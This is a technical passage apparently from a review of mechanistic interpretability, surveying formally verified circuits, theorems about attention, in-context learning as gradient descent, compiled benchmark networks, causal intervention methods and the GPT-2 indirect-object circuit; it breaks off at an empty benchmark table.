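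This argument relies on the strong assumption that if some components take certain values on one input and the rest take certain values on another, some input in Z′ produces the whole mixture. Two neurons that always have equal activations violate this assumption, because a mixture can give them different activations. If the assumption fails, the proof that the circuit matches the network still holds, but the circuit may not be subset-minimal.

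Finding the smallest possible faithful circuit requires a different method. Hadad and colleagues define a blocking set as a group of components such that any circuit excluding all of them is unfaithful. Every faithful circuit therefore contains at least one component from each blocking set. If the test is monotonic, the smallest collection of components that includes at least one from every blocking set is the smallest faithful circuit. Listing all the blocking sets is usually impractical, but listing those with up to three components gives a lower limit on the circuit's size. In tests on a network that recognises handwritten digits, some circuits from the basic algorithm were as small as this limit, so no smaller faithful circuit exists for those images.

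### What verification found in small vision networks

In four small networks, Hadad and colleagues compared verified circuits with circuits the same algorithm found when it tested only sample images. They then used α,β-CROWN to check whether each sampling-based circuit stayed within the tolerance across the whole region. The table gives average circuit sizes and running times.

| Task | Components in network | Sampled circuit size | Verified circuit size | Sampled circuits that held across the region | Time, sampled | Time, verified |
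|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects and animals) | 72 filters | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 612 s |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 48 filters | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 991 s |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 8 filters | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 180 s |

All the verified circuits held, which was guaranteed because the algorithm never removes a component without a proof. The more informative results are how often the sampled circuits failed and how few extra components the verified ones needed.

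However, the comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of verification. The sampling method tested each circuit on only three unaltered images, and a researcher who also tried random or adversarial changes would have caught some of the failures. Each verified circuit also covers only three images of one class and their close neighbours, so the results do not show that one circuit recognises all traffic signs of a given type.

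The failure rate also depends on what counts as a match. In the main classification experiments, the circuit's logit for the correct class had to stay within 2 of the network's, or within 5 for traffic signs. This doesn't constrain the other logits, so the circuit and the network could still give different answers. On MNIST, 73 per cent of sampled circuits passed when the correct class only had to keep half of its original lead over the runner-up, and 6 per cent passed when every logit had to stay within 4 of the network's.

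Larger regions require larger circuits. When Hadad and colleagues raised the permitted change per pixel on MNIST from 0.01 to 0.05, the average verified circuit grew from 15.8 to 28.8 of the network's 31 neurons. None of the sampled circuits held. The verified circuits kept their guarantee but didn't explain much, because they contained nearly the whole network.

Circuits found using zeros or average values as replacements were robust to patching in 33 to 63 per cent of cases, depending on the task and the replacement. On MNIST, the verified circuits were smaller, averaging 17.0 neurons, compared with 20.0 for zeros and 19.2 for averages. On CIFAR-10, all three methods kept about 65 of the 72 filters. There, 31 per cent of the checks on the unverified circuits timed out.

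### Checking language models one layer at a time

Transformers are harder for verifiers than these vision networks. Ladner and Althoff work with unmodified language models, but check only one layer at a time. They study two stand-ins that researchers use to interpret a layer. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds the layer's activations from a short list of features, and a transcoder imitates a block of neurons. Like Hadad and colleagues, they combine each stand-in with the original in one network and look for the largest difference between the two.

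The domain is a sentence and the variants made by swapping in synonyms. The verifier gives an upper limit on the worst difference, and an adversarial attack gives a lower one. For the sparse autoencoder at layer 1 of GPT-2, the upper limit was below 1, which is about as much as synonyms change the model's own activations. Both limits rose in later layers. The rise in the lower limit shows that the stand-ins become less accurate, so loose bounds don't fully explain the rise in the upper limit.

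Ladner and Althoff then retrained the autoencoder at layer 6, which reduced the verifier's limit by about 90 per cent. Even so, they could prove for only two or three of the top 20 features that they would stay in the top 20 under rewording. Some of this instability may come from GPT-2 itself, whose next-token prediction changed for 21 per cent of the variants with one word swapped for a synonym.

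Because verifiers can't yet track the whole set of sentences through the model, Ladner and Althoff draw a region around the activations of reworded sentences at each layer separately. The guarantee doesn't cover a rewording whose activations fall outside that region.

### Rebuilding a language model so that a proof is possible

Somani takes the opposite approach and changes the model until a solver can handle one of its circuits. The main task is to close a quotation with the right mark, single or double. The claims concern only the choice between those two tokens, on a fixed list of prompts D. If d_C(x) is the circuit's choice on prompt x, and P(x) is the choice of a short reference program, the four properties are:

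| Property | Formal statement |
|---|---|
| Functional equivalence | d_C(x) = P(x) for every x in D |
| Invariance | d_C(x) = d_C(x′) whenever x and x′ differ only in ways declared irrelevant |
| Edge necessity | For every connection e in the circuit, there is an x in D for which removing e changes d_C(x) |
| Robustness | d_C(x) stays the same if every entry of the final residual stream changes by at most ε |

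The properties are not fully independent, because equivalence already implies invariance if the reference program ignores the irrelevant differences. Edge necessity is fairly weak, since one prompt per connection is enough to satisfy it.

Robustness has a simple exact test when the last step is linear. Let m be the logit of the chosen token y minus the logit of the other token t, and let u_y and u_t be the weight vectors that turn the residual stream into those logits. Changing each entry of the residual stream by at most ε can reduce m by at most ε times the sum of the absolute differences between the entries of u_y and u_t. The choice of y is robust to every such change exactly when m is larger than that amount.

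Somani first verified all four properties in a transformer with about 8,000 weights, on a task with quotation marks and a similar one with square and curly brackets. Each task had 128 inputs, and the circuits had three and six connections.

The direct method did not work for a model the size of GPT-2. Attention multiplies activations by other activations, so the formulas are no longer piecewise linear, and at that size they are intractable. LayerNorm, which rescales activations by an amount that depends on the input, adds divisions and square roots. Somani trained a model with simpler versions of some parts and then removed all 25 LayerNorm steps, which increased its prediction loss by only 0.0087.

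Somani also searched this model for existing circuits and tested each candidate on new prompts. The results were close but rarely exact. One bracket circuit was right on 247 of 256 new prompts, and its successor on 255 of 256. The last quotation circuit, with 17 connections, was right on 511 of 512. The last bracket circuit was right on all 512, but it had 340 connections and included all 144 of the model's attention heads. The two tasks require the same algorithm with different symbols, so Somani attributes the difference in size to how the model distributes the two behaviours rather than to their difficulty.

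Somani then used a procedure called verified distillation to build a circuit for quotation marks that a solver could check. The circuit replaces the attention patterns of two heads with fixed programs. Each program selects the positions its head attends to using only the tokens and their order, while learned matrices still determine what the head adds to the residual stream.

Installing a program doesn't guarantee that the model relies on it. With both original heads removed, the model had still chosen correctly on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts, so it already had a backup route. After ordinary retraining, it got every prompt right with or without the programs. Somani therefore froze all the other weights and trained only the matrices that carry the programs' output. With the programs switched off, the model is exactly the same before and after this training, which proves that the training created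 no new way around them, although the old backup route remains.

The final circuit has three connections: from the token embeddings to the first block of neurons, from there to one program-controlled head, and from that head to the logits. It passed all four checks on the 1,280 prompts in 66.61 seconds. Removing any one connection changed the choice on 640 prompts. Changing every entry of the final residual stream by up to 0.015 did not change the choice.

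By this stage, almost no work remained for the solver. For each prompt, the circuit reduces to exact arithmetic with fractions, and Somani acknowledges that running all 1,280 prompts would be enough to compare the choices. The solver mainly adds a check of robustness, which covers infinitely many changes to the activations. The proof applies to the rebuilt model and the listed prompts, and Somani reports that the circuit fails on an input outside the list.

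### Certifying that a circuit survives changes to the dataset

A circuit can also be unreliable because it depends on the particular examples researchers used to find it. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) offer a guarantee against this. They take any existing method for finding circuits and run it on 1,000 random subsets of the dataset, each made by deleting every example with probability p. They certify that a component is in the circuit if it appears in more than a fraction τ of the resulting circuits, and that it is outside if it appears in less than a fraction 1 − τ. They make no claim about components in between, and leave them out of the certified circuit.

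Their theorem says that certified decisions stay the same after any r additions, deletions or substitutions in the dataset, where r is the whole-number part of

log(1.5 − τ) / log p.

The formula holds because random deletion removes all r altered examples with probability pʳ, and the original and edited datasets then give identical subsets. The edits can therefore change a component's expected share by at most 1 − pʳ. The share stays above one half if it starts above τ and pʳ is at least 1.5 − τ. Because Anani and colleagues estimate the shares from a sample, the guarantee holds with 99.9 per cent confidence.

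The main vision experiments use p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, so the guarantee covers a single edit. With larger datasets, it covers up to 59. On three language tasks in GPT-2 Small, certified circuits used 38 to 75 per cent fewer connections than ordinary ones and kept the same perfect accuracy. The method works on standard models because, unlike Hadad and colleagues' method, it doesn't need a neural network verifier.

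But the theorem is about the stability of the procedure for finding circuits, and a stable procedure can still find the wrong circuit. One that always returned the same arbitrary circuit would pass for any number of edits. The accuracy results don't fully settle whether the circuits are right either. On a set of especially difficult photographs, the certified circuits for individual classes averaged 94 per cent, compared with 7 per cent for the full network. Anani and colleagues take this as evidence that the circuits capture the concept. However, they test each circuit only on images of its own class, so a "crocodile" circuit that labelled every image "crocodile" would score 100 per cent. A circuit that succeeds on images where the network fails is also not reproducing what the network does on those images.

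## What hand-built networks and theorems about architectures can show

Compact proofs and verified circuits start from the weights of one trained network. Theorists also prove statements about an architecture, meaning all networks with the same layout, whatever their weights. Three kinds of results are easy to confuse.

| Result | Logical form | What follows for a particular trained network |
|---|---|---|
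| Construction | Some weights make the architecture carry out algorithm A | It could use A, but may not |
| Limit | No weights make the architecture compute function f | It doesn't compute f |
| Training result | Gradient descent, under stated conditions, reaches weights that carry out A | It uses A if its training met those conditions |

Gradient descent is the standard training method, in which each small change to the weights goes in the direction that most reduces the error.

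A proven limit on a class of networks applies to every trained network in that class without anyone having to inspect the weights, whereas a construction describes only the network that somebody built. A small example of such a limit is that the max-of-four network cannot exceed 27 per cent accuracy without a working head.

### A limit on what attention heads can compute

In *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention*, Viswanathan, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026) worked out how many attention heads a simple transformer needs to compute certain functions of n bits. The transformer has one layer of heads and no neurons. A fixed query token follows the bits, and the network answers "yes" if a weighted sum of the final values at that token exceeds a threshold.

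As in the cubic proof for max-of-four, each head contributes a fraction N/D, where D is the total attention weight. Because each bit is 0 or 1, N and D are both linear in the bits. With H heads, the network's score is therefore

S = c + N₁/D₁ + … + N_H/D_H,

where every D is positive, and the answer is "yes" when S is positive.

With one head, S has the same sign as cD₁ + N₁, which is linear. A linear score can't compute parity (whether the number of ones is odd), even for two bits. It would have to be positive on 01 and 10 but not on 00 and 11, yet any linear function has the same total over the first pair as over the second.

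Two heads are enough for two bits. If t is the number of ones, one suitable score is

S = 35/(t + 2) − 15/(t + 1) − 4,

which is −1.5, 0.17 and −0.25 when t is 0, 1 and 2. A head can produce either fraction by attending more to ones than to zeros, so that the query token's share of attention shrinks as t grows.

To get the general limit, we multiply S by all the D's, which gives a polynomial of degree at most H with the same sign as S. If the function is symmetric, meaning that it depends only on t, we can average this polynomial over all orderings of the bits to get a polynomial in t alone. The averaged polynomial must change sign every time the function's answer changes as t goes from 0 to n. Its degree is at most H, so it can change sign at most H times, and the network therefore needs at least one head per change. Viswanathan and colleagues also construct networks that achieve this minimum,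 so the number of heads required is exactly the number of changes, which is one for a majority vote and n for parity.

GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, found the main proofs in about nine and a half hours. It then wrote them in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and people checked that the Lean statements had the intended meaning. Two other teams reached the same count for parity around the same time.

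If a network of this type gets the parity of eight bits right on all 256 inputs, it must have at least eight heads, so any explanation in which a single head does the whole calculation is wrong. Viswanathan and colleagues took up the problem because, in a network trained on modular addition, parity was hard to read from any one head but almost perfectly readable from all of them together. The theorem suggests that the architecture may force a network to spread such a calculation across its heads.

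But the theorem doesn't cover networks with a second layer or a block of neurons, and language models normally have both. It also concerns exact computation, so a network with too few heads could still be right on many inputs. The limit disappears with enough heads, since 2ⁿ − 1 heads can compute any function of n bits.

### An attention layer that takes a step of gradient descent

Language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) proposes that the model does this by carrying out gradient descent on the examples as it processes them.

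They support this with a construction. Suppose the prompt contains the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the model has to predict y when x is 3. Gradient descent could fit the formula y = wx, starting from w = 0. If the loss is half the average squared error, the gradient at w = 0 is −(1×2 + 2×4)/2 = −5. One step with a learning rate of 0.4 gives w = 2, so the prediction is 6.

An attention layer can reach the same answer without calculating w. It scores each example by multiplying its x by the new x, which gives 3 and 6. It then multiplies each score by the example's y and adds the results, 3×2 + 6×4 = 30. Multiplying this sum by 0.2, the learning rate divided by the number of examples, gives 6. The two procedures do the same multiplications in a different order, so they agree on any set of examples. The construction needs tokens that contain both x and y, and "linear" attention, which leaves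 out the step that converts scores into fractions adding up to one.

Von Oswald and colleagues then trained one linear attention layer on random problems of this kind. After they corrected for a harmless difference in scale, the trained weights closely matched the constructed ones, and averaging the two sets of weights left the error unchanged. The trained layer also failed in the same way as gradient descent on inputs larger than those in training. These comparisons of weights and behaviour, rather than the construction itself, are good evidence that the trained layer uses the constructed algorithm.

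Deeper networks matched gradient descent less closely. Networks with two and five layers did better than the same number of steps of plain gradient descent. They matched a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at each step, with extra constants that the researchers tuned to fit. For five layers, averaging the trained and constructed weights increased the error.

### Do language models do this?

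Von Oswald and colleagues suggested that language models learn in context through similar mechanisms, though they expected their findings to explain only part of the process. Dai and colleagues made the stronger claim that GPT-style models in effect fine-tune themselves on the examples in the prompt.

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, objected that the existence of suitable weights doesn't show that ordinary training produces them. Von Oswald and colleagues had trained their networks only on regression problems laid out as examples, whereas language models learn from ordinary text.

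Shen and colleagues' best evidence is that the language model LLaMA-7B changed its predictions when they reordered eight examples in a prompt. Gradient descent on a batch of examples adds up their contributions, so their order makes no difference. LLaMA-7B was also more sensitive to order than versions of gradient descent that process examples in sequence. The change in predictions rules out an exact match with batch gradient descent, but LLaMA-7B could still be doing something similar.

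They also point out that, at LLaMA's size, more than 99.99 per cent of the entries in the constructed query and key matrices would be zero, whereas the real matrices have far fewer zeros. This objection is weaker because, as von Oswald and colleagues had noted, only the products of certain matrices have to match the construction, and matrices with few zeros can have a product that is mostly zeros.

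*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) re-examined the evidence for the stronger claim. Dai and colleagues had measured how closely the change in a layer's attention output when a model sees examples in its prompt matches the change when it trains on them. Deutch and colleagues corrected this measure and applied it to a network with random weights, which can't learn in context. The random network scored at least as high as the trained one on four of five datasets, and neither scored above 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match. On a second measure, based on attention weights, the trained network did better on three of the five.

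The stronger claim also has a structural problem. In gradient descent, the change to a layer depends on the layers after it, because the error arises at the output. But when a model processes a prompt, each layer can use only what earlier layers have calculated.

None of this refutes the weaker claim that some part of a language model carries out gradient descent on a small model of the task. Shen and colleagues tested a version of this claim by fine-tuning one matrix in one layer. The results still differed from in-context learning, but they couldn't search all the possible parts.

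More recent work shows that the claim can also be true in a nearly empty sense. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, consider the vector that attention passes to the next block of neurons. Call it a when the prompt has no examples and a′ when it has them. If W is the block's first matrix, define

W′ = W + W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖².

Then W′a = Wa′, so replacing W with W′ has exactly the same effect on the block's output as adding the examples. This holds for almost any network, trained or not, and the network never calculates W′.

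Dherin and colleagues also show that the successive changes to W as the prompt grows can be written as steps of gradient descent. They acknowledge that any series of changes can be written this way with a suitable choice of loss at each step. The description becomes informative when the loss measures success at the task. They derive such a loss for linear attention with specially chosen weights. This is another existence proof, and it leaves open what language models do with ordinary prompts.

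### A proof that training finds a circuit

*How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2024) proves that training finds a circuit called an induction head. If B followed A earlier in the text and A appears again, the induction head predicts B. This takes two layers of attention. The first gives each token a copy of the token before it, and the second finds tokens whose copy matches the current token.

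In the main example, each training sequence is generated from a new random table of probabilities for which token follows which. Memorising one table doesn't help with other sequences, so the network has to estimate the probabilities from what followed earlier appearances of the last token in the same sequence.

The first layer has an adjustable number, initially zero, for each pair of positions, which controls how strongly the later position attends to the earlier one. Nichani and colleagues show that gradient descent raises a number fastest when the earlier token gives the most information about the later one. The preceding token gives the most, because all the tokens before it influence the later token only through it. Attention to the preceding token therefore grows until it makes up nearly all of the layer's attention. The second layer then learns to match tokens. For long sequences,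 the final loss is close to the lowest possible, and the network also works on tables unlike those it trained on.

The network in the theorem is much simpler than a normal transformer. Nichani and colleagues first trained two-layer attention networks with fewer restrictions and saw that all but a few blocks of weights stayed small. For the proof, they fixed that pattern in advance, left one block adjustable in each attention layer, and trained the first layer before the second. They also used the exact average loss over all possible sequences, rather than a finite sample. The experiments therefore provide the evidence that the overall pattern emerges, and the proof shows how the adjustable blocks develop once it is in place.

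When each token depends on several earlier ones, a network can be built by hand with one attention head for each dependency. Networks trained on this task converge to the same construction, but there is no proof that they must.

### Compiled networks as answer keys

If researchers build a network themselves, they know which circuit it contains and can check whether an interpretability method finds it. Some write the weights by hand, as ARC did for models that find the second-largest number in a list. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) automates this with a compiler that translates code into weights.

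Tracr takes as input a program in RASP, a language that Weiss and colleagues introduced in 2021 to describe what transformers can compute. Some RASP instructions change the value at each position separately, as a block of neurons can. Others select positions and average the values there, as an attention head can.

For example, a two-step program calculates what fraction of the letters so far are "x". On the input x, a, c, x, the first step marks each x with a 1 and every other letter with a 0, giving 1, 0, 0, 1. The second step averages the marks up to each position, giving 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Tracr turns the first step into a block of neurons and the second into an attention head. It works out which values each variable can take, arranges the parts in layers, and gives each variable its own dimensions of the residual stream.

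Compiled networks are tidier than trained ones. Most of a compiled network's weights and activations are zero, and its variables never share dimensions, whereas trained networks appear to represent more features than they have dimensions. A method could therefore succeed on a compiled network because the circuit is unusually easy to see.

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained new networks to imitate compiled ones. During training, they made matching interchange interventions in both networks and penalised the new one when the outputs differed. An earlier version of this method allowed components with no assigned role to affect the output, so they added a penalty for that. Of the benchmark's 86 networks, 85 are based on Tracr programs and one is based on a simplified circuit from GPT-2. In the example they plot, the weights are distributed much like those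 of an ordinary trained network.

They tested five methods for finding circuits on 16 of these networks. ACDC, which uses activation patching to decide which connections to keep, did clearly better than subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over the network's parts. An earlier comparison, mostly on circuits that people had found by hand, had found no clear difference between the two. Edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of each patch, did poorly, but a version that combines gradients from several points was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC.

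This ranking may partly reflect how the benchmark was made. Gupta and colleagues found that the networks had very small gradients, possibly because training continued until they perfectly matched the programs on the validation data. Small gradients would put some of the methods that rely on them at a disadvantage.

Gupta and colleagues found that replacing the activations of components outside the official circuit with averages had no effect, but replacing them with zeros sometimes had one. They concede that the circuits treated as ground truth may not be entirely correct, though the result also fits the common view that zero ablation is unreliable.

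Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on these small networks won't give faithful results on leading language models. Success is less informative, because each network has only one circuit and a language model has many. The benchmark is also hard to expand. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* reports that the same training was applied to 30 more model–task pairs and only 8 passed the researchers' check. Its researchers know of no established way to obtain a provably correct circuit for a real-world transformer.

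## The case for causal experiments: changing internal states and measuring the effect

Researchers can test an explanation of a network by changing something inside the running model and comparing the result with what the explanation predicts. They can start doing this without a proof and without knowing the correct explanation in advance.

*Causal Abstraction* points out that, in one sense, we already know every causal fact about a neural network, because we have its weights and the arithmetic that combines them. But we lack a simpler account that people can understand. On the interventionist view of explanation, such an account is correct to the extent that it predicts how the network would behave if its internal states were different. Observation can't establish this, because an activation can track something that no later part of the network uses.

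Networks are also unusually good subjects for experiments. Interpretability researchers can set each internal variable to an exact value and rerun the network on the same input, which scientists who study weather, brains or economies can't do with their subjects. A single test takes about as much computation as running the model two or three times, whatever the model's size.

### Four experiments on a network that adds

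Suppose a network adds three digits, a, b and c. We hypothesize that one component stores S = a + b and a later part adds c. On the input (1, 2, 3), the network outputs 6.

In an ablation, the researcher runs the network on (1, 2, 3) but sets the component to zero. If an activation of zero represents S = 0, the answer falls to 3. This shows that the component affects the answer on this input, but not what the component stores.

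In **activation patching**, the researcher records the component's activation on a source input (4, 5, 6), inserts it into a run on the base input (1, 2, 3), and measures how much the answer changes.

In an **interchange intervention**, the researcher makes the same swap but also works out what the hypothesis predicts. The source has S = 9 and the base has c = 3, so the network should answer 12 if the hypothesis is right. If the component stored the total of all three digits, the answer would be 15. If it stored only a, the answer would be 9, and if it had no effect, the answer would still be 6.

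But 12 is also the answer if the component stores b + c, since 1 + 11 = 12. Each source digit is 3 larger than the matching base digit, so replacing the sum of any two base digits with the matching source sum raises the answer by 6. With the source (4, 5, 0), the answer should be 12 if the component stores a + b, but 6 if it stores b + c. A test therefore needs many pairs of inputs, including pairs for which rival explanations predict different answers.

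**Path patching** changes the component's activation along some routes and leaves it alone on others. Suppose the component feeds one part that writes the tens digit and another that writes the units digit. If only the tens part receives the new S, the network answers 16, with the 1 from 12 and the 6 from the original answer. If only the units part receives it, the answer is 2. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced path patching to separate a component's direct effect on the output from effects that pass through other components.

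### From single swaps to causal abstraction

Researchers call the proportion of swaps that give matching answers interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). For n pairs of a base input bᵢ and a source input sᵢ,

IIA = (1/n) Σ 1[N(bᵢ; H ← sᵢ) = A(bᵢ; S ← sᵢ)].

N(bᵢ; H ← sᵢ) is the network's answer on the base input when component H's activation is replaced with its activation on the source input. A(bᵢ; S ← sᵢ) is the algorithm's answer on the base input when S is replaced with its value on the source input. The bracket is 1 if the two answers are equal and 0 otherwise. With random digits, a component that has no effect on the answer would still score 6.7 per cent, because the base and source inputs sometimes have the same value of S.

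Causal abstraction is a stricter relation because the translation from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables must stay consistent under every intervention, for intermediate variables as well as the final answer.

IIA compares only final outputs. Erik, a researcher writing on the Alignment Forum, explains that even a score of 100 per cent doesn't prove that the algorithm is a valid abstraction of the network. In the extreme case where both always give the same constant output, the algorithm could contain any number of invented steps and still score 100 per cent.

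A second difficulty is that a network may spread a variable across several neurons. For example, one neuron might hold S + c and another S − c, while the network outputs the value of the first. The two neurons hold 6 and 0 on (1, 2, 3), and 15 and 3 on (4, 5, 6). Swapping the first neuron gives 15 and swapping the second gives 6, so neither swap gives the predicted 12.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for a better set of axes. In this example, a rotation of 45 degrees gives one axis that depends only on S and another that depends only on c. Swapping the value on the S axis and rotating back puts the neurons at 12 and 6, so the answer is 12. DAS keeps the network's weights fixed and learns the rotation by gradient descent, so that the results of the swaps match the algorithm's predictions as often as possible. *Causal Abstraction* extends the theory to variables spread across neurons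 in this way. Because DAS is trained to find agreement, a high score also raises the question of identifiability.

### Replacing everything that shouldn't matter

Causal scrubbing, developed at the nonprofit Redwood Research, tests a hypothesis by changing activations in ways that should not affect the output. When the adding network runs on (1, 2, 3), a researcher can replace the S component's activation with the one from (0, 3, 8), because both inputs have S = 3. The information about c can come from (7, 7, 3), and every activation that is irrelevant under the hypothesis can come from a random input. If the hypothesis is right, the network should still output 6.

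When one component feeds several later ones, causal scrubbing makes a separate copy of it for each route, so each route can carry activations from a different input. This makes the test more demanding, but the number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) notes that this growth often makes the method impractical.

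Erik argues that each test probably accepts some explanations that the other rejects. Causal scrubbing compares average outputs before and after the replacements, so errors on different inputs can cancel. Like IIA, it does not measure whether the intermediate steps match.

### Checking the steps as well as the answer

*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) proposes four axioms that cover both the steps and the answer. It divides the network and the proposed algorithm into the same number of steps. One function, α, translates activations into the algorithm's variables, and another, γ, translates back. Each condition in the table must hold with probability at least 1 − ε on inputs from a stated distribution.

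| Axiom | Condition at each step i |
|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | The network's translated state matches the algorithm's state after i steps |
| Component equivalence | The same, but the algorithm performs only step i, starting from the network's translated state |
| Prefix replaceability | Replacing the network's first i steps with the algorithm's leaves the final answer unchanged |
| Component replaceability | Replacing only step i leaves the final answer unchanged |

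The prefix axioms are there because small errors at separate steps can compound. Researchers can estimate each ε by counting failures on test inputs.

Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a two-layer transformer that decides whether a logical formula can be true. Each formula has ten clauses and up to five true-or-false variables. According to their interpretation, the first layer sorts the formula into clauses. In the second layer, 34 neurons evaluate the formula under different assignments of true and false to the variables, and the network answers "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is strongly active.

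Palumbo and colleagues compared two descriptions of the 34 neurons. In the simple one, a neuron switches on if any assignment on its list makes the formula true. The other uses decision trees, which also allow an assignment to switch a neuron off. The simple description mispredicted the neurons' combined state on about 31 per cent of formulas, and the decision trees did so on about 18 per cent. But when they replaced the neurons' activations with each description's predictions, the network's final answer changed on 0.3 per cent of formulas with the simple description and 1.3 per cent with the decision trees. The description that was less accurate about the neurons would therefore have scored better on a test of outputs alone.

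The axioms still leave important choices to the researcher. In the replacement test, γ set each active neuron to 2, although α counted anything above 0.5 as active. Without this boost, the two descriptions changed the answer on about 13 and 25 per cent of formulas. The result also depends on how a match is defined. Palumbo and colleagues tested an earlier explanation of a network that does modular addition. The explanation matched perfectly when they treated two intermediate states as equal if they had the same later effects, but it failed on every input when they instead rounded the values at one step to one decimal place.

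### How GPT-2 works out who receives the drink

The best-known circuit in a language model comes from Wang and colleagues' study of GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads. In the task they studied, called indirect object identification, a typical sentence first mentions that Mary and John went to the store, then breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The model should supply the other name, "Mary". On 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong name 99.3 per cent of the time, and the average difference across all the sentences was 3.56.

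Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They path-patched each head's direct route to the logits, using activations from a sentence with three unrelated names. Patching three of the heads greatly reduced the right name's lead. These "name movers" attend to a name and copy it to the output. Patching the routes into the name movers then revealed four heads that reduce their attention to the repeated name, John. Heads further back detect the repetition. Together, these heads find the names, rule out the repeated one and output the other.

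The repetition signal might convey which name is repeated or where that name first appeared. Observation could not separate these explanations, because the two go together in any ordinary sentence. Wang and colleagues patched in signals from sentences with a different repeated name in the same position, which had little effect. Changing the position instead of the name had at least 88 per cent of the effect of patching the four steering heads, so the signal mostly carries the position.

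When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, the right name's lead fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads took over their role. Anyone who relied on this result alone might have concluded that the name movers hardly matter.

The final circuit has 26 heads. To test it, Wang and colleagues replaced the activations of all other heads with averages from the three-name sentences. The right name's lead fell by 0.46 from the full model's 3.56, so the circuit kept 87 per cent of it. A simpler circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that reduce this lead, came closer to the full model, with a gap of 0.1.

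Wang and colleagues realised that a circuit could score well while missing a redundant part of the mechanism. To test for this, they removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model and compared their behaviour. The two still behaved alike when the heads were chosen at random. But when the researchers searched for heads whose removal would make the two differ, they found a set that produced a gap of 3.09 between them, nearly as large as the model's original lead. The circuit's 26 heads were therefore not the whole mechanism.

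### What happened to the 87 per cent

Miller and colleagues repeated the test with other reasonable methods. They tried replacing connections instead of whole heads, using activations from single sentences instead of averages, and making the replacements at every token rather than only where the circuit required them. Depending on the combination, the score could rise above 100 per cent, meaning that the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does, or fall below zero. When they tested individual connections at specific tokens, which matches the original claim most closely, the median score was well above 100 per cent.

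There may be no single correct method of ablation, because the method partly determines which task the circuit has to perform. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with the Tracr network that calculates the fraction of letters that are "x". One connection carries only the position of each letter to the attention head. Replacing its activation with zero destroys that information, so the connection belongs in the circuit. Replacing it with the activation from another input changes nothing, because the positions are the same, so the connection can be left out.

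Scores also vary widely around the average. Miller and colleagues found scores in the tens of thousands of per cent for some individual prompts. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) compared the circuit's output with the model's on a random sample of a million pairs of normal and altered inputs. The worst cases were more than five standard deviations from the mean.

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested sentences on which the three-step algorithm should fail. They added either "Mary was happy" in the middle so that both names appeared twice, or two such sentences so that Mary appeared three times.

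| Prompt | Right name's lead, full model | Right name's lead, circuit | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Both names repeated | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Mary appears three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The circuit did much better than the model because of the way researchers isolate it. Only the second "John" in the prompt keeps its route into the heads that detect repetition, so the procedure itself supplies the name to avoid. In the full model, one of the steering heads divides its attention between the two repeated names. When Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on the altered prompts, they found the same heads, with 92 and 85 per cent of connections overlapping. The earlier experiments had found heads that matter, but the three-step algorithm did not fully describe what those heads do.

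Formal tests give similar results. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested whether the circuit performs as well as the model on a random prompt, whether removing it destroys the model's ability, and whether every connection is needed. The circuit failed all three tests, and about 20 per cent of its connections could be removed without much loss. But it was significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90 per cent of the model's connections, so its success was not due to chance.

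The task also has no single natural circuit size. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) reports that, in a conventionally trained model, a circuit needed 1,000 connections to reach 85 per cent faithfulness, 4,000 to reach 90 per cent and 16,000 to reach 95 per cent. In a version trained to resist adversarial inputs, the circuit needed 2,000 to reach 95 per cent.

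### Which methods find circuits and variables

With so many possible choices, comparing methods requires a common test. *MIB* (2025), short for Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, fixes the tasks, the models and the altered inputs that supply the replacement activations. Its largest model is Llama-3.1 8B, which has 8 billion weights. For a circuit C in a network N, it measures faithfulness as

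f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m is the right answer's lead and ∅ is the network with every component patched. Each method has to produce circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1 to 50 per cent of the network. One of the benchmark's scores is the area between the resulting curve and perfect faithfulness, so zero is best.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports results from a competition based on the benchmark. The table shows some of the standard methods that entrants had to beat.

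| Method | Indirect object, GPT-2 | Indirect object, Llama | Simple multiple choice, Llama | Hard science questions, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
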